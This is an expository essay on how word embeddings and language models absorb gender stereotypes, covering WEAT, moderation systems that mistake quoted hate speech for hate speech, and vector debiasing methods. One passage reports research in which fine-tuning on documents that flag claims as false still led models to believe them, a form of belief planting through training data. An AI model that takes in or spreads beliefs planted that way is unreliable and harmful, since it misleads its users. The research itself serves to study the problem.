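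Many critiques and sympathetic reports of harm offer something close to an external explanation. A columnist who blames women's poverty on unequal pay puts "women" near "poverty", and readers who accept the argument may associate the two more strongly without thinking less of women. The studies apply less well to "hysteria". A critic who calls female hysteria a myth denies that women have the trait, so sympathy for women's circumstances can't explain why a reader would associate women with hysteria.

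WEAT can be misread in the same way because its lists of unpleasant words can include harms that people suffer, such as "assault" and "abuse" in the list that Brunet and colleagues used. If a newspaper often reports assaults on members of a group, the group's name will move towards the unpleasant words, as it would if the newspaper called those people dishonest. The score can't show whether writers consider the group bad or think it is mistreated.

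### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Andreychik and Gill could separate prejudice from empathy because they could ask people questions. In Nosek's *Moderators of the Relationship Between Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*, people took association tests on 57 pairs of things and also stated which item in each pair they preferred. The two measures correlated positively for 52 of the pairs, but the average correlation was only 0.36, so test scores accounted for about 13% of the variation in stated preferences on average. A person who scores as biased against a group can say they disagree with the stereotype, and researchers can compare that statement with the score.

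A word vector doesn't show why two words are close, so a researcher who wants to know has to go back to the training sentences. Those sentences often come from thousands of writers who disagree with each other, so the vector can't represent any one person's view.

Banaji and colleagues say it is a mistake to treat a person's IAT score as a measure of the surrounding culture, because the person has absorbed the association and may act on it. An embedding, however, consists only of patterns from its training text, so it is correct to treat its associations as a record of that text.

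Their argument from behaviour partly carries over to word vectors. If a program that ranks job applicants uses the vectors and gives women lower scores, the women lose out whether the association came from sexists or from feminists. Banaji and colleagues mention a similar disagreement among American judges, some of whom would judge a policy by its effects and others by whether it was intended to discriminate. But the harm depends on what the program does with the vectors, and a WEAT score alone doesn't show that.

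### When rejecting a stereotype teaches it

Readers don't always understand a critique as its writer intended. The sentence "Girls are as good as boys at math" expresses equality, but Chestnut and Markman (2018) found that it suggests to people that boys have more natural talent. The sentence makes boys the standard for comparison, and people take the standard to be the more typical or prominent case.

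*Just as good* describes two experiments that tested whether people could also learn a new stereotype from such sentences. The participants were 288 adults and 337 children aged 7 to 11. Some read about invented skills, for example that girls are as good as boys at "trewting", and others read about activities with no strong stereotype, such as snapping. Both adults and children inferred that the gender named second was naturally better. Nobody had heard of trewting, so they must have inferred this from the sentence itself.

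An embedding would often learn a similar association from these sentences, but for a different reason. GloVe gives nearer neighbours more weight, so the gender word closer to the skill counts more. The table shows these weights, assuming a window of at least seven words. The last column follows from Chestnut and Markman's explanation, and the third sentence is a new example they didn't test.

| Sentence | "Girls" and "trewting" | "Boys" and "trewting" | Gender that readers should think better |
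|---|---|---|---|
| Girls are as good as boys at trewting. | 1/7 | 1/2 | Boys |
| Boys are as good as girls at trewting. | 1/2 | 1/7 | Girls |
| At trewting, girls are as good as boys. | 1 | 1/6 | Boys |

In the first two sentences, the gender that serves as the standard is also closer to the skill, so the embedding and the readers agree. In the third, the standard is still "boys", but "girls" is right next to "trewting". The agreement is therefore a coincidence of English word order, and the experiments don't show that people learn from co-occurrence as GloVe does. The experiments are a good example of the linguistic side of stereotyping, which Devinney accuses research on language software of neglecting.

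The effect has appeared in several experiments, some of them with children. Markman's group ran the first ones. In a student thesis, *"Girls Are as Good as Boys" Implies Boys Are Better*, Doherty concluded that the effect occurs only "in the absence of explicit awareness", so it may depend on people not noticing the wording. The effect concerns comparisons, so it doesn't show how people read "The idea that women are prone to hysteria is a myth".

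Other messages against prejudice can backfire because they put pressure on people. According to University of Toronto Magazine, the first experiment in *Ironic Effects of Antiprejudice Messages* (2011) divided 103 non-Black undergraduates into three groups. One group read a brochure that emphasised choice and explained why reducing prejudice was worthwhile. Another read a brochure that urged them to combat prejudice and comply with social norms, and the third read only definitions of prejudice. The brochure that applied pressure led to more prejudice than no brochure. A second experiment used subtler cues to prime the same two kinds of motivation, and pressure again increased prejudice.

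With about 34 people in each group, the first experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects, and neither experiment seems to have been independently replicated. The result would also have no counterpart in an embedding, because the researchers varied the pressure on readers rather than how often a group's name appeared beside a trait.

The closest thing to a test of co-occurrence in people is a classic experiment on hostility. People rearrange scrambled words into sentences, many of which describe hostile acts, and then read about a stranger whose behaviour is ambiguous. In the original 1979 study, those who had seen more hostile sentences judged the stranger to be more hostile. *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* repeated the experiment in 29 laboratories, with 2,123 people in a close copy and 2,579 in a looser one. The differences were 0.09 and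 0.05 standard deviations, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The experiment wasn't about gender, and reading hostile sentences for a few minutes is very different from reading newspapers for years. Still, the results give little reason to think that merely seeing words together shifts people's judgements as readily as co-occurrence shifts a word's vector.

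## Whether models that read context tell criticism from endorsement

A contextual model produces different vectors for "hysteria" in "Women are prone to hysteria" and "The idea that women are prone to hysteria is a myth". Unlike word2vec or GloVe, it can therefore represent a writer's rejection of a claim. But a model that recognises a critique in its input can still have learned stereotyped associations from the critiques in its training data.

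### How the rest of a sentence changes a word's vector

Most contextual models today are transformers. A transformer starts with a fixed vector for each word, much like an embedding, and combines it with information about the word's position. It then updates every vector with information from the others, in a step called attention. In simplified form:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × V xⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

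- xᵢ is the current vector for word i.
- sᵢⱼ is a score computed from the vectors of words i and j. It is high if word j matters for interpreting word i.
- aᵢⱼ turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
- V is a matrix, learned in training, that determines what information passes from one word to another.

Suppose that in "Women's hysteria is a myth", "hysteria" scores 2 for the word "myth" and "is" scores 0. If we ignore the other words, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the new vector for "myth" contains mostly information about "hysteria". A transformer repeats this many times, with other calculations in between, and the vector can come to include information about "women's" as well. It can then represent a relation between all three words, so the two invented corpora about hysteria and courage would no longer produce the same vectors.

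"Not" and quotation marks can likewise change the vectors of the words around them. The design allows this, but a model has to learn it from its training text. In *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), Truong, Baldwin and colleagues described negation as a major bottleneck for models such as BERT.

Word order matters too. BERT uses the words on both sides of a word to compute its vector, but GPT models, which write text one word at a time, use only the earlier ones. In "The idea that women are prone to hysteria is a myth", a GPT model computes the vector for "hysteria" without any information about "myth", though the vector for "myth" can reflect the whole sentence. If the sentence begins with "It is a myth that", the vector for "hysteria" can also reflect the rejection.

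### Replies to hate speech and misinformation

In 2024, Gligorić and colleagues tested whether language models could tell harmful statements from the replies that argued against them. They first asked the models whether a text used hateful or false language or only mentioned it. Then they asked whether the text was hate speech or misinformation, which is what a moderation system has to decide. The table shows the results for GPT-4, the best model they tested.

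| | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in which GPT-4 mistook mention for use | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Replies flagged as harmful | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| Replies flagged after the prompt explained the distinction | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Harmful statements flagged | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| Harmful statements flagged after the prompt explained the distinction | 77.6% | 89.6% |

The older GPT-3.5 misclassified mention as use less often, in 7% and 8% of the replies, but mainly because it answered "mention" more often overall, including for half of the false statements.

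The two kinds of error tended to occur together. GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use and 4.5% of the others. These figures imply that it flagged about 7% of replies overall, which doesn't quite match the table, so they may come from a separate run. The hate-speech results are less certain than the misinformation results because they seem to be based on only 90 replies, of which GPT-4 flagged eight.

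The prompt that reduced the errors included definitions of use and mention, an explanation that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, examples, and an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4 could therefore apply the distinction fairly well, but often didn't unless prompted to. The examples or the explanation alone helped less than the full prompt.

Models made more errors on text with quotation marks, even though these should make a mention easier to recognise. GPT-4 flagged 25% of the misinformation replies that contained quotation marks and 10% of those that didn't, but only about 20 replies contained them, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Gligorić and colleagues think the errors were more common because people tend to quote word for word when the language is especially severe. Models also made more mistakes on replies containing words such as "vaccine" and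 "mRNA", and fewer when the writer rejected the claim in strong terms such as "fake" or "lies".

Errors also varied by the group under attack. GPT-4 flagged 12% of the replies defending Jewish people but about 1% of those defending women. If this pattern held elsewhere, critiques of prejudice against women would be among the easier for such a model to recognise.

### Models and moderation systems since then

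Nobody seems to have repeated this test on the leading models of 2025 and 2026, but in related tests some small models do far worse than GPT-4 did. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested three open models on sentences that quote a declaration of hatred and call anyone who says it a bigot. The best model overall, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, labelled 94% of these sentences as hate speech. Another, Mistral, misjudged 35% of a broader group of misleading but harmless sentences, and 23% when the prompt included a note about content that is offensive but not hateful.

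Commercial moderation services had similar trouble, though the extent is less clear. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Google's Perspective, in 2024 and examined a sample of 928 texts that the services had wrongly flagged. Between 6% and 9% of each service's errors were replies to hate speech, and at most 5% involved negation. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often the services flagged such replies. Neutral or descriptive sentences that mentioned a minority were a larger problem.

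Some systems still rely heavily on single words. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent more than 107,000 messages through the automatic filter of the streaming site Twitch. The filter missed up to 94% of the hateful messages in some sets, but removed all of them once the researchers added slurs. Live chat filters have to work very quickly, which makes simple methods attractive. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) also reports that models trained to find hate speech gave some of their highest scores to tweets that only quoted or mentioned it.

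*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports the recent test most closely related to gender. The test uses generated pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, that contain the same slur against women. In the example pair, one sentence says that someone called a woman the slur, and the other says that doing so is wrong. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels the first sentence misogynistic and the second harmless.

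Even simple models that use only words and word fragments did fairly well after training on other sentences of this kind. The best got both halves right in 82% of the slur pairs, by using words such as "galat" ("wrong"). This fits the earlier observation that word counts preserve some trace of a writer's stance, which a program can use if it is trained to look for words of rejection.

A leading large language model labelled all 416 sentences in the wider test correctly, but it had helped to create the test, and the sentences follow a few dozen simple patterns. One label is also debatable, because the test counts a sentence reporting that someone called a woman a slur as misogynistic, although by the usual definition the sentence only mentions the slur. The model marked two patterns of this kind as borderline. The perfect score therefore shows that the model could recognise a plain condemnation,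 but not how it would handle a long article that quotes a prejudice, describes an assault and only later states an opinion.

Performance also differs greatly among recent models. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) measured what share of randomly chosen posts the models flagged. People flagged 2.4%, and Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6% however the researchers presented the rules. With one presentation of the rules, Gemma 3 flagged 55% and Llama 4 49%. The test covered moderation in general, so it doesn't show how many of the wrongly flagged posts were critiques.

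The best models of 2026 can probably recognize a sentence such as "Female hysteria is a myth" as criticism. The remaining errors matter most where a platform uses a small model or a word filter, or where the critique is long or indirect.

### What a model learns from training on critiques

During training, a GPT model adjusts its internal numbers to make each next word in the text more probable. For a text with words w₁ to w_T, it reduces the sum

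L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives to each word after seeing the words before it. One term for the critique is −log p("hysteria" | "The idea that women are prone to"). Raising this probability from 1% to 10% lowers the sum by 2.3, whether the next words are "is a myth" or "is correct".

Training on an endorsement makes "hysteria" more probable after "Women are prone to". The critique has the same four words before "hysteria", so training on it may also make "hysteria" more probable in sentences that lack "the idea that". But the model also has to predict "myth", and it can do that better by learning that "The idea that" often introduces a claim the writer rejects. Training can strengthen both patterns, and the formula doesn't show how much the first will affect other sentences.

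In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models (trained them further) on documents that stated a claim and flagged it as false. Afterwards, the models tended to treat the claim as true. One of the false claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. According to Ars Technica's report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, models trained on the negated documents predicted that Sheeran would beat a user who runs the distance in 12 seconds "by a massive margin".

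Repeating the denial many times didn't prevent the effect, nor did presenting the documents as fiction or as the work of an unreliable source. Specific corrections, such as naming Noah Lyles as the real winner, helped more, but the models still treated the six false claims as true 39.9% of the time on average.

The wording of a denial may matter. In informal experiments described in *gabeorosan's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false. They accepted the false claims significantly less often if a credible expert rejected them or if the document came from a known writer of fiction. The second result seems to conflict with the finding about fictional documents, unless the difference comes from naming a particular author. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *Negation Neglect*, a commenter suggested another explanation for the effect: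 much of what people call "fake news" online is true, so a model may learn from its original training text not to trust such labels.

These findings are the best evidence that a contextual model could learn a claim from a critique that rejects it. They also make it more plausible that the refusals in Jiao and colleagues' test could influence a model in an unwanted direction. But the documents focused on a few invented facts, which the models learned through fine-tuning. A model's original training text contains stereotypes about women in many forms, along with endorsements, jokes, histories and evidence against them. Researchers who retrained a model without the critiques of hysteria would need to test both whether it associates women with hysteria and whether it asserts that women are prone to it.

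### Associations in GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from ordinary web text, in which critiques, stereotypes and reports of harm were mixed. OpenAI examined GPT-2's associations before releasing the largest version. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report that researchers had the model continue phrases such as "The victim" and "The criminal" at least 100 times each, then sorted the results by hand. The criminals were mostly men, and the victims were slightly more often men than women. Male victims had more often suffered shootings, stabbings and beatings, while female victims had more often suffered sexual misconduct and domestic abuse.

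The Guardian was the tenth most common source in GPT-2's training text, so GPT-2 was trained partly on the same material that Leavy and colleagues studied. The GPT-2 test gives clearer results than a list of nearest words because the model's continuations describe events and can show who attacked whom. If GPT-2 had learned from news about violence that women are violent, the criminals it described should have included many women.

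Solaiman and colleagues suggest that the differences reflect American crime statistics, in which men and women are victims about equally often but of different crimes. GPT-2 could have learned this pattern from news reports alone, so the test provides no evidence that critiques contributed. With 100 continuations, the margin of error on a share near one half is about 10 percentage points, so the slight excess of male victims could also be chance.

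*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* by Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, is more directly relevant to critiques. The team had seven sizes of the model describe people of different races, then used a sentiment dictionary to score the words in the descriptions. "Black" had the lowest score in five of the seven sizes. The researchers warned that text discussing slavery is often negative, so a group could score low on this test for historical reasons.

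They offered this as a caution and didn't measure how much of the difference it explained. The warning applies both to historians who condemn slavery and to writers who merely describe it, since both use words such as "cruel" and "chains". It also shows that a contextual model doesn't remove the problem if researchers score its output one word at a time. The errors Mittal and colleagues found in their BERT-based program had a similar cause.

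### Whether larger models correct for reporting bias

A larger model might rely less on how often words occur together and more on what the whole text implies. Researchers have tested this with colours, where the right answers are easy to establish. Most people think of bananas as yellow, for example, but because nobody needs to be told this, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021, *The World of an Octopus*).

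They asked people how often 521 kinds of object come in each of 11 colours, and had language models answer similar questions. The models' answers had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the word counts but only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's ratings. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*. The table shows how often each method chose an object's most typical colour.

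| Method | All objects | Objects with one typical colour |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of neighbouring words in books | 36.3% | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa, 335 million parameters | 37.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 63.1% | 82.3% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 64.9% | 80.8% |

The prompts for GPT-3 and PaLM included five worked examples. RoBERTa's didn't, but its result uses the best of ten prompts for each object, which inflates it. As PaLM grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters, the correlation of its answers with people's ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while their correlation with the word counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60.

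The larger models had therefore partly overcome reporting bias about colour, but not necessarily by reasoning about what writers leave out. The word counts cover only two or three words in a row, so they can miss longer passages that state an object's usual colour. Liu and colleagues point out that a large model may be better at remembering those passages, or at interpreting words such as "most" in the question.

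No study seems to have tested whether this carries over to social groups. Solaiman and colleagues found no significant difference in gender associations between the 774-million-parameter and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of GPT-2, but Liu and colleagues would count both as small. In the GPT-3 paper, the differences in sentiment between races narrowed only slightly in the larger models.

The result may be different for gender stereotypes. A model gets better at colours by agreeing more closely with people, who know what colour bananas are. But people's answers about traits such as being emotional may themselves be stereotypes, so a model that matched them more closely could become more biased. Violence would be easier to test because crime surveys provide an independent standard. Researchers could ask models of different sizes how often men and women are victims of each crime, and check whether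 the larger models' answers are closer to the surveys and further from newspaper coverage.

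## What happens when associations are removed from the vectors

Many developers download pretrained word embeddings and never see the training text, so if an association worries them, they can change only the vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) described the best-known method for this in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They used word2vec vectors trained on Google News and scaled each one to length 1, so that the cosine similarity of two word vectors is their dot product.

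### How the method works

The first step is to find the gender direction. Subtracting "he" from "she" gives a rough version, but a single pair can be unreliable because its words have other uses. "Man", for instance, also occurs in "oh man!" and "man the station". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took the differences within ten pairs, including "woman" and "man", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John", and calculated the direction, g, that accounts for most of the variation among them.

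Next, someone has to decide which words should be neutral. It is easier to list the exceptions, so the researchers searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female" and "husband" and picked out 218 words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother". A classifier then looked for similar words in the embedding's full vocabulary of 3 million, producing a list of 6,449 exceptions. All other words counted as neutral. "Assault" and "hysteria" aren't gendered by definition, so both would normally count as neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues call the choice of neutral words subjective and say it should ideally suit the application.

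The third step removes the gender component from each neutral word w:

new w = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

The dot product w · g measures how far the word leans towards one gender. Subtracting (w · g) g from w removes this lean, and dividing the result by its length makes its length 1 again.

The last step equalises pairs such as "woman" and "man". These words keep a gender component, because otherwise they would lose much of their meaning, but the method makes them mirror images of each other. If ν is the average of the two vectors after removing its gender component, the new vectors are

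ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

Any neutral word is now equally close to both.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the first is the gender component, with negative values for female. Let "woman" be (−0.8, 0.6), "man" (0.8, 0.6) and "assault" (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine between "woman" and "assault" is (−0.8) × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. For "man" and "assault", it is 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

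Removing the gender component from "assault" leaves (0, 0.8), and restoring the length gives (0, 1).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Assault" | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine of "woman" and "assault" | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| Cosine of "man" and "assault" | 0 | 0.6 |

The formula uses only the vectors, so the result does not depend on why "assault" was close to "woman". Columns excusing assaults, protests against assaults and police reports could all have produced the vector (−0.6, 0.8), and the method would turn it into (0, 1) in each case. The method also raises the similarity between "man" and "assault" from 0 to 0.6, although the training text has not changed.

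"Woman" and "man" were already mirror images here, so equalising them changes nothing, but real pairs are less symmetrical. In the Google News vectors, "female" and "male" both leaned female, and Bolukbasi and colleagues guessed that phrases such as "male nurse" or "she was assaulted by the male" might be the reason. If "female" is (−0.8, 0.6) and "male" is (−0.28, 0.96), the neutral vector for "assault" has a cosine of 0.6 with "female" and 0.96 with "male". Equalising moves the pair to about (−0.63, 0.78) and (0.63, 0.78), which makes both cosines 0.78.

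The change in this example is exaggerated. Across 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, the average absolute cosine with the gender direction was 0.08, compared with 0.6 for "assault" in the example. Removing a component of 0.08 takes away less than 1% of a vector's squared length, so most of the word's other relationships stay almost the same.

The method worked well in the researchers' own tests. They had a program generate 150 analogies between "she" and "he", and ten people judged each one. The judges rated 19% of the analogies as reflecting a gender stereotype before debiasing and 6% afterwards. To complete the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to", the original vectors gave "nurse" and the new ones gave "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed.

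### What removal can erase

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the paper that introduced WEAT, argues that awareness is better than blindness. It distinguishes between how a program represents the world and how it acts on that representation. It argues that debiasing the vectors removes information from the representation, while the harm comes from the program's actions.

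They write that "eliminating bias is eliminating information; eliminating prejudice takes more thought", and give the example of stereotypes about occupations. These would be harmful in a program that assesses job applicants, but a program that reads old job advertisements to work out whether men or women did a job needs those associations. Ideas about what counts as prejudice also differ between cultures and change over time, which makes it hard to build one correction into the vectors.

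Bryson (2016) also asked in a blog post who should choose the new meanings. If programs write text using altered associations, readers may pick them up. Editors and academics have long influenced language, but Bryson questioned whether technology companies should now set the norms, and whether the law would regulate them.

In a later experiment, reported in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) compared the gender associations of 62 occupations with the proportions of men and women in those jobs in the United Kingdom. The correlation was 0.57 in the original GloVe vectors. After the researchers removed a gender direction, it fell to 0.178 and was no longer statistically significant. They present this as a success, and it may be one for a hiring program, but it removes information that anyone using the vectors to study employment would need. The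 loss may not be complete, since with only 62 occupations the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.4.

The same applies to violence. A search engine that ranks pages by cosine might need the link between women and assault to find a women's refuge when someone searches for help after an assault. A support service that sorts messages by topic could need it too. Researchers studying how The Guardian writes about women do need it, because removing the association would remove what they are trying to measure.

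However, the argument depends on the association being reliable information. It often is for occupations, but less so for violence, because the vectors depend on which crimes newspapers report and how they word them.

In the worked example, the original vectors would put a page for male survivors at the bottom of the results, with a cosine of 0. That would be a serious error, since many men also suffer sexual harassment or assault. The debiased vectors would rank the pages for men and women equally, even though women suffer it more often. Neither set of vectors is a good guide to who needs help, and the search engine would do better to use crime surveys or records of what its users need.

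The association between women and "hysteria" reflects the fact that people have often called women hysterical. It gives no accurate information about women's health, but a program that looks for sexist insults could use it, and so could a historian.

### Difference awareness in language models

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues would rather keep the associations and give programs explicit rules about how to act, much as a person can know a stereotype and still decide to treat people fairly. They admit they have no simple algorithm for this. Narayanan repeated the idea when the final paper appeared, saying in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* that programmers should treat biases as part of language and decide explicitly which ones are acceptable.

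Language models can take such rules as written instructions. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of instructing models to give unbiased answers. They argue that fairness sometimes requires a model to recognise differences between groups. They classified 32 of 37 earlier sets of fairness tests for language models as rewarding models that treat all groups alike.

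Wang and colleagues divide tests into three types. Descriptive tests cover facts, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. Normative tests cover values, such as which of two insulting assumptions does more harm. Correlation tests, such as WEAT, measure associations without specifying whether the answer should match the world as it is or as it should be. They left correlation tests out of their own collection for this reason, and because associations can be useful. Linking women with shopping may seem harmful, for example, but a model must encode the link to recognise the stereotype.

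Their collection has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. They calculate two scores:

difference awareness = A / (all questions where the groups differ)

contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

A is the number of questions on which the model correctly picks out a group, and F is the number on which it picks one out when it should treat both alike. Suppose a model gets 600 of the 1,000 "different" questions right and picks out a group on 200 questions where it should treat both alike. Its difference awareness is 600 / 1,000 = 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that always answers "both equally" would have a difference awareness of 0.

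GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two well-known older tests, but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. Wang and colleagues then gave three of the larger models four debiasing prompts from earlier research, such as instructions to avoid stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. One model had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when prompted to be fair, it answered that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences led them to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't have.

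The main exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum because of persecution. The debiasing prompts raised difference awareness on this set, which is the closest to the question of who suffers violence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the prompts made the models more likely to grant asylum to one group instead of denying it to both. So this study doesn't confirm the fear that debiasing erases knowledge of who is harmed, though the fear is reasonable.

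The study also tested giving instructions to models from 2024, which is quite different from deleting a direction from word vectors. The results combine questions about gender, race and religion, so they don't show whether knowledge about women declined more or less than other knowledge.

### When a program has no use for the link

Information about who is harmed is irrelevant to some programs. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a web search for a doctoral student in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, where John's and Mary's pages are nearly identical except for their names. Because male names are closer to computing words in the vectors, a search engine that uses the vectors could rank John's page above Mary's.

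An association with "hysteria" could cause similar harm. Suppose a program ranks applicants for a stressful job partly by how far the words in their applications are from words such as "panic" and "hysteria". If female names are closer to those words, women would rank lower, wherever the association came from.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe another case, although they oppose debiasing. A simple program might rate film reviews by adding up how close their words are to pleasant and unpleasant ones. It would score a review lower if the actors had African-American names. Because WEAT's unpleasant words include "assault" and "abuse", sympathetic newspaper reports of assaults on women in the training text could likewise lower the score of a review of a film about a woman.

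The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues accept that debiasing "has its place", and Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that the original vectors might suit special cases in which gender statistics are useful. They disagree about the default. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend erring towards neutrality because programs might amplify stereotypes. This makes sense for vectors that strangers will download and put into systems nobody has checked, but less so when a team knows what its program is for and can correct the program's decisions directly.

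### Methods that keep some gendered meaning

Some methods try to reduce stereotyping while preserving other information in the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues also offered a softer version of their method, which transforms the vectors to shrink the gender component of neutral words while changing the vectors' dot products as little as possible. A parameter sets the balance between the two aims. This version removed less of the stereotyping than the full method. *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (2019) reports better results with another method that dampens the relevant directions instead of deleting them.

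Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, wanted to keep gender information because fields such as medicine and social science need it. Their method, GN-GloVe, reserves one number in each vector for gender. It minimises a sum of three terms:

J = J_G + 0.8 × J_D + 0.8 × J_E

- J_G is GloVe's usual objective, which fits the co-occurrence counts.
- J_D pushes the reserved number apart for words that are male and female by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress".
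- J_E is the sum of (v · w)² over all neutral words, where w is a word's vector without the reserved number and v is the gender direction among the remaining numbers. It is smallest when neutral words have no gender component there.

A user can then keep the reserved number or drop it. In principle, a researcher studying crime could keep the lean of "assault" towards women, while a company could drop it from a hiring program. This suits the problem of critiques better than deleting the association for everybody. But the reserved number doesn't record where the lean came from, so the user can't keep the part due to crime reports and drop the part due to sexism.

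GN-GloVe was better than two other versions of GloVe at telling definitions from stereotypes. Each of 440 test questions offered four pairs of words, and the task was to choose the pair most like "he" and "she". One pair differed by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress", one reflected a stereotype, such as "doctor" and "nurse", and two were unrelated. GN-GloVe chose the pair that differed by definition 97.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for ordinary GloVe and 84.1% for GloVe after Bolukbasi and colleagues' method. However, most of these pairs had served as examples in GN-GloVe's training. On the 40 questions about two new pairs, GN-GloVe scored 75%, ordinary GloVe 57.5%, and GloVe after Bolukbasi and colleagues' method 25%.

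### Debiased words still cluster by gender

All these methods define bias mainly by the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information remains in the rest of the vector, because debiasing barely changes how close neutral words are to one another. Suppose the unit vectors for "assault" and "trauma" have a cosine of 0.5, and each has a gender component of −0.2. Removing those components and rescaling the vectors to unit length gives a cosine of (0.5 − 0.04) / 0.96, or about 0.48. The words no longer lean towards "woman", but they are almost as close to each other as before.

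Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender before debiasing, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They used a program to sort these 1,000 words into two groups by how close their vectors were, without information about the words' gender. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict which way a word had originally leaned, and tested it on 4,000 others. Finally, they counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours had leaned male, and compared this with the profession's own original lean.

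| Test | Bolukbasi's method: before | After | GN-GloVe: ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups match the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts the original lean | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of a profession's lean with its male neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two tests, so both methods left most of the information in place. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". On WEAT, male and female names still differed in how close they were to career and family words.

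These numbers come from the words with the strongest gender associations, and they partly reflect topics. The most female words in the Google News vectors included "bra" and "breastfeeding", while the most male ones included "rookie" and "training camp". Words about sport would form a group even if nobody had ever linked sport with men. Bolukbasi and colleagues also aimed to keep words about fashion or football together, so Gonen and Goldberg count as hidden bias something that the method was partly designed to preserve. A group of football words can be both useful and biased, because it helps with understanding football and also lets a program guess a person's gender.

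Gonen and Goldberg worry most about that guessing. They warn that a program trained on past hiring decisions could learn to favour words typical of men's CVs, even if it never uses names or pronouns. For example, a woman might mention volunteering at a rape crisis centre. After debiasing, "rape" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near other words that appear mostly on women's CVs. They didn't build a hiring program, so they show that one could discriminate, but not how much it would.

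The result also implies that debiasing can only partly remove the associations that critiques produce. It can remove the direct link between "women" and "hysteria", but "hysteria" stays close to "irrational" and "emotional" because both critics and sexists have used these words together. "Hysteria" also stays close to "myth", which preserves a trace of the writer's stance. Even removing the direct link is not always reliable. Silva and colleagues found that removing the gender direction worsened a score that had started near zero.

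Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, accepts Gonen and Goldberg's findings but disputes the assumption that all remaining associations are harmful. "Delicate" can suggest subtlety, sensitivity or weakness when applied to women, and Calado thinks the harm begins when people use the idea of weakness to argue that women need men's protection or control. Calado also objects that equalising treats the genders as symmetrical when language doesn't. Unlike "bachelor", "spinster" is an insult and isn't used in the name of a degree. The essay has no measurements, but its second objection fits the case of assault well, because making "assault" equally close to women and men treats an unequal pattern of violence as a flaw in the vectors.

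### Do bias scores predict harm?

Removing an association matters to users only if it changes what a program does. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether changes in WEAT scores, which dozens of papers had used that year, predict changes in a program's errors. They trained word2vec and a similar method, fastText, on English and Spanish text, then made the embeddings less or more biased by changing the training text or adjusting the finished vectors. Each time, they measured the WEAT score and the errors of a program that used the vectors.

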